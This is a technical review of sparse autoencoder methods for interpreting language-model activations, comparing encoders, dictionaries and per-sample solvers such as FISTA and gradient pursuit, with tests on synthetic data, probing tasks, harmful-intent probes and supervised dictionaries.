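Barin-Pacela and colleagues still blame the encoder in parts of the study. After reporting that SAEs level off however many dimensions they have, they write that "the amortised encoder remains the bottleneck". But the SAEs in that experiment differ from FISTA in their dictionaries as well as their encoders, so the experiment can't show that the encoder is the bottleneck. In an appendix, they report that FISTA on the frozen SAE dictionaries consistently improves on the SAE encoders, most of all on new combinations.

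The published abstracts contradict each other too. In the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (August 2026), Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources" and that per-sample inference substantially improves performance on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. In the abstract listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning the same year, they name dictionary learning as the limiting factor and say that replacing the encoder does not close the gap. In *Compositional Sparse OOD*, the page that accompanies their code, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also attribute SAE failure to wrong dictionary directions.

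Some of this is a difference of emphasis, since an increase from 0.25 to 0.4 is a substantial improvement on the SAE but leaves most of the gap open. The claim that the encoder dominates all other sources of error is harder to defend, because in the central swap, changing the solver helped most SAEs only a little, while changing the dictionary helped a lot. In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues, who include David Klindt from the original study, cited that study for its conclusion that the dictionary was the main problem.

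### The missing combination

The large-scale tests don't include an SAE encoder trained to work with the true dictionary, so nobody can calculate the interaction between the encoder and the dictionary.

Take 0.3 as a typical MCC for an SAE dictionary with either kind of inference, and 0.95 for the true dictionary with FISTA. If x is the missing score, the interaction is

I = 0.95 − x − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.95 − x

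The published swap is compatible with both x = 0.95 and x = 0.5. At 0.95, the interaction would be zero and the encoder would be harmless. At 0.5, the interaction would be 0.45, so more than two thirds of the total improvement of 0.65 would appear only when both parts are correct.

Other evidence suggests that x is well below the ceiling. O'Neill and colleagues found that an SAE encoder did worse than per-sample inference on the true dictionary, although they tested only 16 features. The TopK dictionary at 100 features is nearly correct, so its results come close to the missing combination, and its encoder still picks the wrong features about half the time.

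Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained an SAE directly on the true codes in their three-feature example, and it still failed on the new combination. Since its training targets were correct, a bad dictionary can't explain the failure. This can happen if, for example, a ReLU encoder computes feature 1's strength as z₁ − ½z₃. The result is correct on every training input, because the ReLU turns negative scores into zero, but too low when features 1 and 3 appear together. Three features in two dimensions overlap far more than features usually do in larger problems, so the example shows that the failure is possible but not how large it would be in those problems.

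Both sets of results make sense if the dictionary and the encoder are each flawed, as in the invented two-by-two table. Replacing the encoder has little effect when most of the dictionary's directions are wrong. Once the directions are nearly right, as with TopK at 100 features, the encoder's mistakes account for much of the remaining error.

Poor inference during training may also contribute to the bad dictionary, as in the BeFOND runs without interactions between features. Vafaii and colleagues describe the two problems as coupled, because the dictionary limits which explanations of an input are available and the inferred strengths determine how the dictionary changes. Replacing the encoder after training can't undo this damage. DL-FISTA may learn better dictionaries because it uses better codes during training, in which case poor inference would be the ultimate cause of the bad dictionary.

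Fitting one SAE encoder to the true dictionary and another to DL-FISTA's would answer much of this. If those encoders did badly, LISTA would be a partial remedy, though it still needs a good dictionary. LISTA, which Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced in 2010, turns the rounds of a FISTA-like solver into the layers of a network and trains them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite it as matching FISTA's solutions with 10 to 20 layers instead of more than 100 rounds.

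### Identifying codes and identifying dictionaries

FISTA's success with the true dictionary shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the codes if the dictionary is known, but not that the dictionary can be learned from the activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call these two problems code-level identifiability and dictionary identifiability.

Code-level identifiability means that, given the dictionary, only one sparse code fits each activation. A classical condition for this uses the spark, the smallest number of dictionary columns that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2m, every code with at most m active features is unique. The four directions in the earlier three-dimensional example have a spark of 4, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single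 active feature. The activation (1, 1, 0) is d₁ + d₂, but it is also about 1.67d₃ − 0.88d₄. Ruling out negative strengths, or preferring the smaller total absolute strength, selects the right code.

Dictionary identifiability is a stronger requirement. It means that only one dictionary fits the data as a whole, apart from the order and scaling of its columns. Suppose two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) always appear together, at varying strengths. With the true dictionary, the activation (3, 1) has strengths of 3 and 1. But a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the same activation with strengths of 2.25 and 1.25. If strengths may be negative, any two directions in that plane that aren't parallel can rebuild all of these activations with two features. The codes are easy to find with the true dictionary, but counting active features gives no reason to prefer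 it over the others.

Proofs that a dictionary is identifiable therefore need assumptions about the data, usually that inputs are sparse enough and that features occur in varied enough combinations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that general global guarantees exist only for new formulations of the problem. For more standard formulations, it cites conditions for local optimality. These conditions can show that a dictionary is better than nearby dictionaries, but not that training from a random start would find it.

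The difference between recovering codes and learning a dictionary matters for claims about scale. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that 4,096 dimensions could support ten million features with up to about 185 active at once, and remark that a larger dictionary is "essentially free" in terms of compressed sensing. That is true of recovering codes when the dictionary is known, but the calculation leaves out what it takes to learn the dictionary.

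### Conditions for identifying both

Nelson and colleagues give conditions under which an SAE is nearly identifiable, meaning that independent training runs on unlimited data would produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the features.

They need a low reconstruction error, dense sampling of the data, and a condition on the dictionary. Take the supports of any two inputs and combine them. For every code z whose active features all lie in this combined set, the dictionary must roughly preserve length:

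(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The combined set matters because the difference between two codes can be nonzero only where at least one of them is active. If W mapped that difference to zero, both codes would produce the same activation, and we couldn't tell from the activation which code produced it. The classical version of this condition, the restricted isometry property, covers every possible combination of features, too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data, so they can measure it on a trained SAE.

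Their remaining condition is that inputs vary enough in which features they contain. For any features i and j, there must be some chance that two inputs share only feature i, and some chance that one input contains i, another contains j, and the two inputs have no features in common. Two features that always appear together, as in the example above, violate this condition.

Nelson and colleagues also modified the TopK SAE to meet the conditions better, in part by allowing negative strengths, as Zhu and colleagues had proposed. The modified version reconstructed activations better than a standard TopK SAE and was more stable between runs.

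Stability doesn't guarantee correctness, since two runs can agree on a wrong dictionary. Nelson and colleagues present stability as a prerequisite, because runs that disagree can't all have found the true features. Codes can also be stable but wrong. In the central swap, FISTA arrived at the same code from either starting point, but for most SAEs that code was still a poor match for the truth.

### Too few samples at scale

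In the largest tests in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, with 10,000 features and far from unlimited data, DL-FISTA's MCC fell to about 0.3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning is the general bottleneck at scale, but they used 5,000 training samples at every size, so each feature had fewer examples as the number of features grew.

| Features | Samples | Average appearances per feature | Result for DL-FISTA |
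|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | MCC about 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | MCC about 0.98 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 100 | works well |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 | fails to find the directions |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 | MCC about 0.3 |

DL-FISTA does well when each feature appears about 100 times and badly when it appears ten times or fewer. The collapse at large sizes could therefore come largely from a lack of data.

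When there are at least as many features as samples, a dictionary can store each training activation, scaled to length one, as a column and rebuild every training sample with a single active feature. DL-FISTA minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features' total strength, with no column longer than one. The stored samples do at least as well on this objective as the true dictionary, because a sum of several features can never be longer than their total strength. Even perfect optimisation therefore wouldn't favour the true dictionary. FISTA avoids this problem when it is given the true dictionary, so it can score 0.97 in accuracy on a task where the training data don't determine the dictionary.

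The same shortage of samples affects the SAEs at 5,000 and 10,000 features, so the useful evidence against their dictionaries comes from the tests with fewer features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of samples only at 100 features. With 5,000 features, it would take about 50,000 samples for each feature to appear 100 times, and they did not test whether DL-FISTA or any SAE would find the right directions with that many.

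## What can be swapped in a real language model, where the true features are unknown?

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so researchers can't make the most informative swaps from the artificial data, or calculate MCC or a ceiling for feature recovery. They can still replace one learned part with another and check whether a measurable score improves, usually reconstruction error, the model's own prediction loss or probe accuracy.

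| What changes | What stays the same | Where a gain points |
|---|---|---|
| The solver | The SAE's dictionary | Inference |
| The dictionary | The solver | Dictionary |
| The dictionary and the solver | The activations and the task | Either or both |
| The original activation replaces the reconstruction | The rest of the model, or the type of probe | Either or both |

### Inference-time optimisation

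Inference-time optimisation keeps a trained SAE's dictionary, discards the encoder and solves for each code afresh. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this on artificial data with FISTA. On language models, a common choice is gradient pursuit, an algorithm that Thomas Blumensath and Mike Davies published in 2008. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to this problem:

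find the h that minimises ‖y − Ŵh‖², with at most k active features and no negative strengths

This objective has no penalty that shrinks the strengths, but solving it exactly is impractical for dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of features. Gradient pursuit finds an approximate solution:

1. Start with an empty code. The remainder r is the whole activation, minus the decoder's offset.
2. Compute how well each direction matches the remainder (Ŵᵀr), and add the best match to the set of selected features.
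3. Collect the match scores of all selected features in a list v, with zeros elsewhere. This is the change in strengths that reduces the error fastest.
4. Change the strengths by v times a step size. The best step size is (r·c)/(c·c), where c = Ŵv.
5. Set any negative strength to zero, recompute the remainder and return to step 2. Stop after k rounds.

Steps 3 and 4 let the algorithm revise earlier strengths, which basic matching pursuit can't do. Suppose the earlier token, with "financial" at 10 and "legal" at 4, also has a third feature at strength 2 whose direction is perpendicular to both. After two rounds, both algorithms estimate 11.2 for "financial" and 3.64 for "legal". In the third round, both add the new feature, but gradient pursuit also lowers "financial" to about 10.1, while matching pursuit leaves it at 11.2. Orthogonal matching pursuit is slower, but it recomputes the best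 strengths in every round and would return exactly 10, 4 and 2.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat gradient pursuit as a practical upper bound on what an encoder can achieve, though they note that it may not find the best code. In the earlier example with four directions, it would make the same first mistake as matching pursuit, and after that it could not return the true code with k = 2.

### Gated SAEs

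A Gated SAE computes which features are present separately from how strong they are, so that the sparsity penalty doesn't shrink the strengths. It recovers more of the model's prediction loss than a standard SAE with the same number of active features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used gradient pursuit to measure how much of this improvement comes from the dictionary.

Gated dictionaries still had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity when gradient pursuit was the solver for both standard and Gated SAEs, so their directions had improved. The gap between the SAE's own encoder and gradient pursuit was also smaller for Gated SAEs, which suggests that their encoders had improved too. On a one-layer language model, correcting only the strengths of a frozen standard SAE, by relearning a scale and an offset for each feature, closed a small part of the gap between standard and Gated SAEs.

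In the same test, gradient pursuit limited to 10 features surprisingly worked better with dictionaries from SAEs with about 100 active features than with those from SAEs with about 10. The solver was the same, so the difference lies in the dictionaries. Strong sparsity pressure during training may damage their directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that the effect could be partly an artefact, because standard SAEs activate many features very weakly, which inflates their L0.

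### Linear and nonlinear error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried gradient pursuit on Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They used dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with about 60 active features, and let gradient pursuit use as many features on each token as the encoder had. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5%.

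They also examined which kind of error fell. The error of an SAE is e = y − ŷ, the part of the activation missing from the reconstruction. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix B that predicts this error from the activation, using 150,000 activations and testing on another 97,000. This splits the error in two:

e = By + n

They call By the linear error and n the nonlinear error. The fit also includes a constant, which the formula omits. Across SAEs, the linear error accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the total error.

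Different faults should show up in different parts of the error. If the dictionary has no direction for Hebrew text, the error on that text includes the missing direction times the feature's strength, which a linear map can roughly predict from the activation. Shrinkage also produces a linear error, because a reconstruction that is 10% too short leaves an error of 0.1y. But if the encoder outputs zero for the "legal" feature whenever its strength is below 3, the error is large for moderately weak legal content and zero for strong legal content, which no linear map can reproduce.

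Gradient pursuit left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suspect that it mainly fixed easy linear faults such as shrinkage. The result is evidence against the encoder as the main source of nonlinear error, but the evidence is limited because any solver restricted to 60 features has to leave out weak ones. SAEs with more active features had less nonlinear error, so some of it may come from that limit.

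At this layer, wider SAEs with the same L0 had less total error but about the same nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left about 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five points lower for interpretability. They infer that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the original SAE had not yet learned than the linear part does. It could also contain structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions.

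Better inference may also have benefits that reconstruction error doesn't measure. Vafaii and colleagues cite an experiment on Pythia-160M by Sun and colleagues (2026), in which relying less on a fixed encoder made probes more selective and generally improved interventions. Reconstruction can also improve without the features improving. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes an SAE fine-tuned from a ReLU SAE for the same model. It reconstructed activations better, but probes on its codes averaged 93.71% accuracy over eight tasks, compared with 93.69% for the original.

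### Replacing the dictionary learner

Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the dictionary and the inference method together. They trained DL-FISTA and SAEs on activations from two language models, then trained a logistic classifier on each method's codes for eight text-classification datasets. The tasks included identifying a person's profession from a biography, the sentiment of an Amazon review and the language of a text. The baseline was a linear probe on the raw activations.

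| Mean test accuracy | DL-FISTA | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 2,048 features | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 features | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Pythia-70M, DL-FISTA leads by 0.17 points, or about 14 of the 8,000 test texts (1,000 per dataset). The raw-activation probe's accuracy varied by about as much between random seeds (standard deviation 0.16). *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* treats differences of up to 0.3 points on a single task as comparable to noise. DL-FISTA's lead is an average over eight tasks, which is less noisy than a single task, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that it was consistent across seeds, but it is too small to matter much in practice.

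The result is clearer on Gemma, where DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 points. Its lead over the raw activations was again small, and it did worse than them at identifying programming languages and natural languages.

We can't tell how much of the gain came from the dictionary and how much from FISTA, because the tables have no entry for FISTA running on the SAE's dictionary. DL-FISTA's codes may also have had more active features than the TopK SAE's, which would have given the classifier more information. And an SAE may need far more data than DL-FISTA to reach its best performance. The Pythia set-up lists only 50,000 training tokens, whereas Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on hundreds of millions to billions of activations.

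The classifier also makes the test easier to pass, because it can use every feature at once. If an SAE splits "lawyer" across 30 poorly aimed directions, a classifier can add them up and still recognise lawyers. Barin-Pacela and colleagues reused probing tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which recommends comparing SAEs with strong baselines for similar reasons. In that study, simple methods without SAEs matched several of the SAEs' apparent successes.

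None of these tests uses new combinations of concepts, which is where SAEs failed on artificial data. Training and test texts come from the same datasets, so concepts that appear together in training also tend to appear together in testing. A proper test might train on positive reviews of books and negative reviews of kitchen goods, then test on the opposite pairings. Even that would control only the two labelled concepts, and the review's tone, length and hundreds of other properties could still predict the answer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts. They say their results show that per-sample inference is practical on real activations, not that it solves the problem of new combinations.

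Another replacement for the dictionary learner skips gradient training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) presents a dictionary made of actual activations, each taken from a particular prompt. Building it takes minutes instead of hours. Replacing activations with ITDA reconstructions worsened Pythia models' predictions about as much as SAE reconstructions did, or slightly more. On Gemma 2, ITDA reconstructions worsened predictions much more than SAE reconstructions did. The Pythia result suggests that low prediction loss doesn't require the directions an SAE learns, so low loss is weak evidence that those directions are the true ones.

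### Splicing reconstructions and errors into the model

Splicing means putting a reconstruction into the running model, as researchers do to compute loss recovered. Adding the error term e to the reconstruction ŷ restores the original activation exactly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) splices in both, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged and lets researchers study the features and the error as separate parts of the computation. On the paper's prompts, with Gemma Scope SAEs that have about 100 active features, the unexplained variance, which is left in the error term, ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22.

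A researcher can also restore only part of the error. Engels and colleagues spliced in the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error, again at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Each part recovered prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more. So the model's predictions depend on the nonlinear error about as much as on an equal amount of linear error.

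This proportionality doesn't hold for every comparison. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that learn only what a linear map from earlier layers can't predict. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones, but they preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

### Probing for harmful intent

Probes can show whether a reconstruction preserves the information needed for a particular task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team included this test in a 2025 report of negative results with SAEs. They trained probes to detect harmful requests in prompts to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The training set contained 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and included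 new jailbreaks and harmful-looking text with an innocent instruction, such as finding synonyms for key words.

A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 even on the new kinds of prompt. Probes on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit it and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the new kinds. The team had expected the opposite, thinking that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

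The team then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. The table shows how much worse they did than probes on the raw activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times larger on new kinds of prompt than on similar ones. A test on familiar data, like the eight classification tasks above, would have missed nearly all of this loss. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs need more active features to describe them and often have larger reconstruction errors, which may partly explain the difference.

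The original SAEs were trained on pretraining text, so the team suspected that they lacked features specific to chat. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones helped about equally. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between SAE probes and the linear probe, but only about a fifth of the gap for reconstructions, which fell from 0.048 to 0.039. Reinitialising some features or adding the probe's own prompts to the training data made no significant difference. Unsuitable training data therefore explains some of the failure but probably not most of it, although the team says its measurements may have been too noisy to detect smaller effects.

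The SAEs did help improve the dataset. One feature responded to question marks, and it separated harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless ones contained questions. The team removed such patterns before training the final probes, which probably helped the linear probe too.

### Where the information went

The team lists several possible reasons the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not favor the meaningful ones.

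The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. If so, the result is weak evidence about the SAE's quality. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggests that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

Marks's objection is a good one for the sparse probes, but it doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions. An SAE that decomposed the activations completely would also reconstruct them exactly, so a probe on the reconstructions would perform as well as one on the original activations. The loss of 0.048 therefore reflects a fault in the SAE.

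It's harder to say which part is at fault. A linear probe on the reconstruction gives each feature a weight that depends on the feature's direction. With probe weights a, its score is

a·ŷ = (Ŵᵀa)·h + a·b

A probe on the code h could weight each feature separately, so the code may still contain information that is hard to read from the reconstruction.

Information can also disappear when the dictionary is adequate. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers a dictionary whose directions cover everything relevant, so that a solver without a sparsity penalty would reconstruct the signal perfectly. An L1 penalty still suppresses information that is spread thinly over many directions. With perpendicular directions of length one and a penalty of λ = 0.25 in the FISTA objective, a signal with strength 2 along one direction shrinks to 1.75. A signal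 of the same total length spread evenly over 100 directions has a strength of 0.2 along each, and the penalty sets all of them to zero. A probe on the reconstruction would find only the first signal. If harmful intent is spread out in this way, learning better directions alone might not help.

### How much blame a swap can assign

A stronger solver on a frozen dictionary gives a lower bound on the harm done by the encoder. Let S be a score where higher is better, such as explained variance at a fixed L0. Then

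S(Ŵ, solver) − S(Ŵ, encoder) ≤ S(Ŵ, best inference) − S(Ŵ, encoder)

Researchers can measure how much error a solver removes when it replaces the encoder. The encoder adds at least that much error with this dictionary, because no solver can beat the best inference. In the experiment by Engels and colleagues, the encoder was therefore responsible for at least the 3 to 5% of unexplained variance that gradient pursuit removed. The remaining error might come from the dictionary, the limit on active features or the representation assumption, but some could still come from inference if gradient pursuit chose poor codes. For the same reason, the encoder could still be adding error even when a solver brings no improvement.

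Changing the dictionary while keeping the solver gives a similar bound for the dictionary. When the dictionary trained with 100 active features beat the one trained with 10, the difference showed the minimum amount by which the worse dictionary reduced performance with that solver. Replacing the whole dictionary learner gives a bound only for the two stages together. On Gemma-2-2B, that bound is about 1.2 points of accuracy for the TopK SAE, assuming the comparison was otherwise fair.

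Each of these bounds depends on the other parts used when measuring it. A small gain from a stronger solver could mean that the encoder is good, or that the dictionary is too poor for any solver to do much better, as with most SAEs in the swaps on artificial data. Each bound also applies only to the score used to measure it.

We would learn more by combining splicing with solver swaps. For example, the DeepMind team could have trained a probe on reconstructions that gradient pursuit computed from the same Gemma Scope dictionary. If the loss on new kinds of prompt had fallen from 0.048 to 0.020, the encoder would have caused at least 0.028 of the original loss. The cause of the remaining 0.020 would still be unclear.

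## Can a swap show that the assumed form of the representation is wrong?

All the swaps so far rely on the assumption that an activation is a sparse sum of directions, with one direction for each concept. This assumption is the hardest stage to test, because the dictionary, the codes and the labels all depend on it, and nobody can supply a language model's true form of representation to swap in. Artificial data rarely help, because most are generated under the same assumption. The nonlinear error that Engels, Smith and Tegmark measured in SAEs could come from a wrong form or from the limit on how many features can be active at once.

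Good reconstruction doesn't settle the matter either, since an SAE can cover a curved surface with flat patches.

Some researchers keep the assumed form and replace everything an SAE learns with directions computed from labels. If these directions work well, the form is good enough and the problem is in what the SAE learned. Other researchers change part of that form and check whether the features improve.

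### Directions computed from labels

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) builds a supervised dictionary for a task that GPT-2 small does well. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small predicted the right name on about 91% of the paper's test prompts.

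In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads involved in this task. Roughly, some heads detect which name occurs twice and where, and others use that signal to copy the remaining name to the output. Makelov and colleagues based their dictionary on this account and described each prompt by three attributes: the correct name (Mary), the repeated name (John), and whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence.

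Every value of every attribute gets its own direction. For Mary as the correct name, it is

u(correct = Mary) = E[y | correct = Mary] − E[y]

Here E stands for an average. We average the activations from all prompts where Mary is the right answer, then subtract the average over all prompts. The repeated name and the order vary freely among the Mary prompts, so their effects cancel out. The reconstruction of an activation is then

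ŷ = E[y] + u(correct = Mary) + u(repeated = John) + u(order = correct name first)

Each prompt has exactly three active features, all with a strength of 1. The method depends on the attributes varying independently, as they do in this dataset. If Mary usually appeared with John, Mary's direction would include part of John's. Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting the directions by least squares in such cases. An attribute that no linear probe can read gets directions close to zero, so including an irrelevant attribute does little harm.

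The labels determine the directions, the support, the strengths and the descriptions, replacing every stage except the representation assumption. A good result is therefore evidence for the assumed form.

### Tests of the supervised dictionary

The main score was the logit difference, which measures how strongly the model prefers the correct name to the repeated one. Makelov and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions and checked how much of this preference remained. In a reverse test, they kept only the average activation plus the error left over from the reconstruction. If that error contains nothing useful for the task, the preference should fall as far as it does with the average alone. The supervised dictionary did well on both tests.

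To test control, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) edited one attribute at a time. For example, changing the answer from Mary to Anna means subtracting Mary's direction and adding Anna's. They compared the edited activation with a real one, taken from the same prompt with Anna in Mary's place. In the first version of the paper, they reported that the model predicted the same next token with either activation in more than 80% of cases for every edit they tried. This is less impressive for the repeated name, because leaving the activation unedited often gives the same prediction.

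The features pass any test of interpretability by construction, because each one is active on exactly the prompts that carry its label. Makelov and colleagues therefore tried a harder test, breaking the heads' attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features. Most contributions were near zero, and the large ones mostly matched the account by Wang and colleagues. Unexpectedly, in one of the heads that copy names, the features for the correct name reduced attention to that name.

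### How the SAEs compared

Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs only on prompts from this task and others on 250 million activations from general web text. When they replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, most task SAEs preserved over 80% of the logit difference, measured against a baseline of average activations. The general SAEs did notably worse.

The control test doesn't require an SAE to have a "Mary" feature. For each edit, a search picks the features whose removal or addition brings the activation closest to the target. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the original activation the edit removed, since an SAE could otherwise pass the test by overwriting the whole activation.

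In the 2024 results, edits with general SAEs often needed 32 or more feature changes to have a noticeable effect, whereas a supervised edit removes one feature and adds another. Some edits with task SAEs worked with two to six changes, but task SAEs still performed worse than the supervised dictionary. General SAEs did no better than task SAEs whose directions stayed at their random starting values.

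All of these were plain ReLU SAEs. In the 2025 version, task-trained Gated and TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary with only two feature changes. These newer SAEs assume the same sparse sum, so this is good evidence that the plain SAEs' poor control came from how they learned. Makelov and colleagues did give the TopK SAEs some help by setting them to three active features, the number in the supervised dictionary.

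A second task, on a small model trained on children's stories, gave a similar result for general SAEs. Each prompt describes a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ends just before the model would name them. Editing the animal with labelled directions gave the new animal the highest probability of any animal in 73% of prompts, close to the 77.1% from inserting a real activation. TopK SAEs trained on the model's general training data didn't match the labelled directions, even when eight features were changed.

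### Occlusion and over-splitting

The supervised dictionary also revealed two faults in the SAEs. The first is feature occlusion, where an SAE learns features for one concept and largely misses another that is slightly weaker. One name-copying head represents both the correct and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But the best SAE had a reasonably good feature (F1 of at least 0.5) for 85% of the correct names and only 10% of the repeated ones. More capacity didn't fix this, even though the SAE had 8,192 features, compared with the roughly 500 the supervised dictionary needed, and was trained on more examples than there are combinations of the three attributes.

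The labelled directions for the correct names were slightly longer than those for the repeated names, which suggested that the difference in length caused the occlusion. Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing share of the correct names' directions from the activations and trained new SAEs on the result. The more they subtracted, the more features the SAEs learned for the repeated names. Artificial data with the same difference in length also produced occlusion, but only when the researchers required a close match between learned and true features.

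Over-splitting is the opposite problem. The order of the names has only two values, and the supervised dictionary represents it with two directions. The SAEs often split it into ten or more features, each with no apparent meaning and active on only a small set of prompts. Different random seeds and training sets produced similar features more often than chance would, so overfitting isn't the whole explanation.

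Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with two noisy clusters of points in 100 dimensions. An SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower loss than the obvious solution, an SAE with one feature for each cluster, at every sparsity penalty they tried. They estimated these losses for unlimited data. In this toy case, the split dictionary's advantage therefore comes from the training objective itself, and neither more data nor a better optimiser would remove it. For the real model, they allow that splitting may not be a fault if a two-valued attribute isn't part of the best sparse description.

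### What success with labels leaves open

If labelled directions are enough to rebuild and control a behaviour, the assumed form is adequate for that behaviour, so an SAE that does worse must have failed at a later stage. This reasoning is sound, but its scope is narrower than it may seem.

A supervised dictionary's failure doesn't show that the assumed form is wrong, because the dictionary can also fail when the form is right but the attributes are wrong. Makelov and colleagues also tried describing each prompt by its first, second and third name. This description sounds just as natural, but it approximated the model's behaviour poorly. A researcher who had tried only those attributes might have concluded that the activations aren't sums of directions.

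Success doesn't prove that the attributes are the ones the model uses, either. Another version of the dictionary gave each name two directions, one for each order, and rebuilt almost the same activations. This result does support the assumed form in one respect, because the larger dictionary could have captured an interaction between name and order but mostly learned the same simple sums.

The test supports the claim that the contributions of different attributes add up, but it provides little evidence about whether each concept is a single direction. A supervised dictionary stores a separate average for every name, so it would work equally well if the names lay along a curve.

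Finally, the prompts came from three sentence templates, and researchers already understood the mechanism behind the task. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that finding good attributes takes work and that open-ended text has no ready-made list of them.

### A direction in an astronomy model

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) makes a similar comparison in AION-1, a model trained on data from five sky surveys. The model receives each image with a map of where the survey's software detected objects. Shifting the map by 25 pixels while leaving the image unchanged lowered the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by a median of 79%.

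Kendiukhov averaged the model's activations under correct maps and subtracted the average under shifted ones. Adding this difference back at one layer reversed 64.3% of the drop, compared with 13.4% for a random vector of the same length. Kendiukhov then replaced the difference with a vector of the same length built from the SAE features that responded most differently to the two kinds of map. Across 15 SAEs, this reversed between 26% and 75% of the drop, and 13 of them did worse than the difference of averages. Changing only the random seed changed the result by up to 18 percentage points.

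So a useful direction exists, and most of the SAEs provide a poorer one. This is another case where the fault comes after the representation assumption, but the evidence is weaker than in the name task. Kendiukhov chose features by how differently they fired, not by their effect on the output, so this rule may have missed better directions in some dictionaries. The subtraction isn't a fully correct component either, because the effect of the map varies between galaxies, and it takes 22 of the 768 dimensions to capture 90% of what the single direction leaves out.

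### Circles and curved surfaces

Other researchers argue that some concepts inherently need several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that GPT-2 small arranges the days of the week in order around a circle, and does the same with the months. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. By this definition, the two coordinates of the weekday circle form a single feature, while latitude and longitude might count as two.

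Their proposed form keeps the sparse sum but lets each term have a few dimensions:

y ≈ V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

The columns of each matrix V span a small space, and f gives the position within it. A standard SAE can still represent a circle, and can do so in more than one way. Put the weekdays on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0°. Wednesday is then at about 103°, with coordinates −0.22 and 0.97. Since strengths can't be negative, an SAE could use four directions, two for each axis, with two features active on most days. It could also learn one direction for each day and activate only one at a time. Training for sparsity favours the seven directions, and no single one of them reveals the circle. Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping similar dictionary directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that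 these models use the circles to calculate with days and months.

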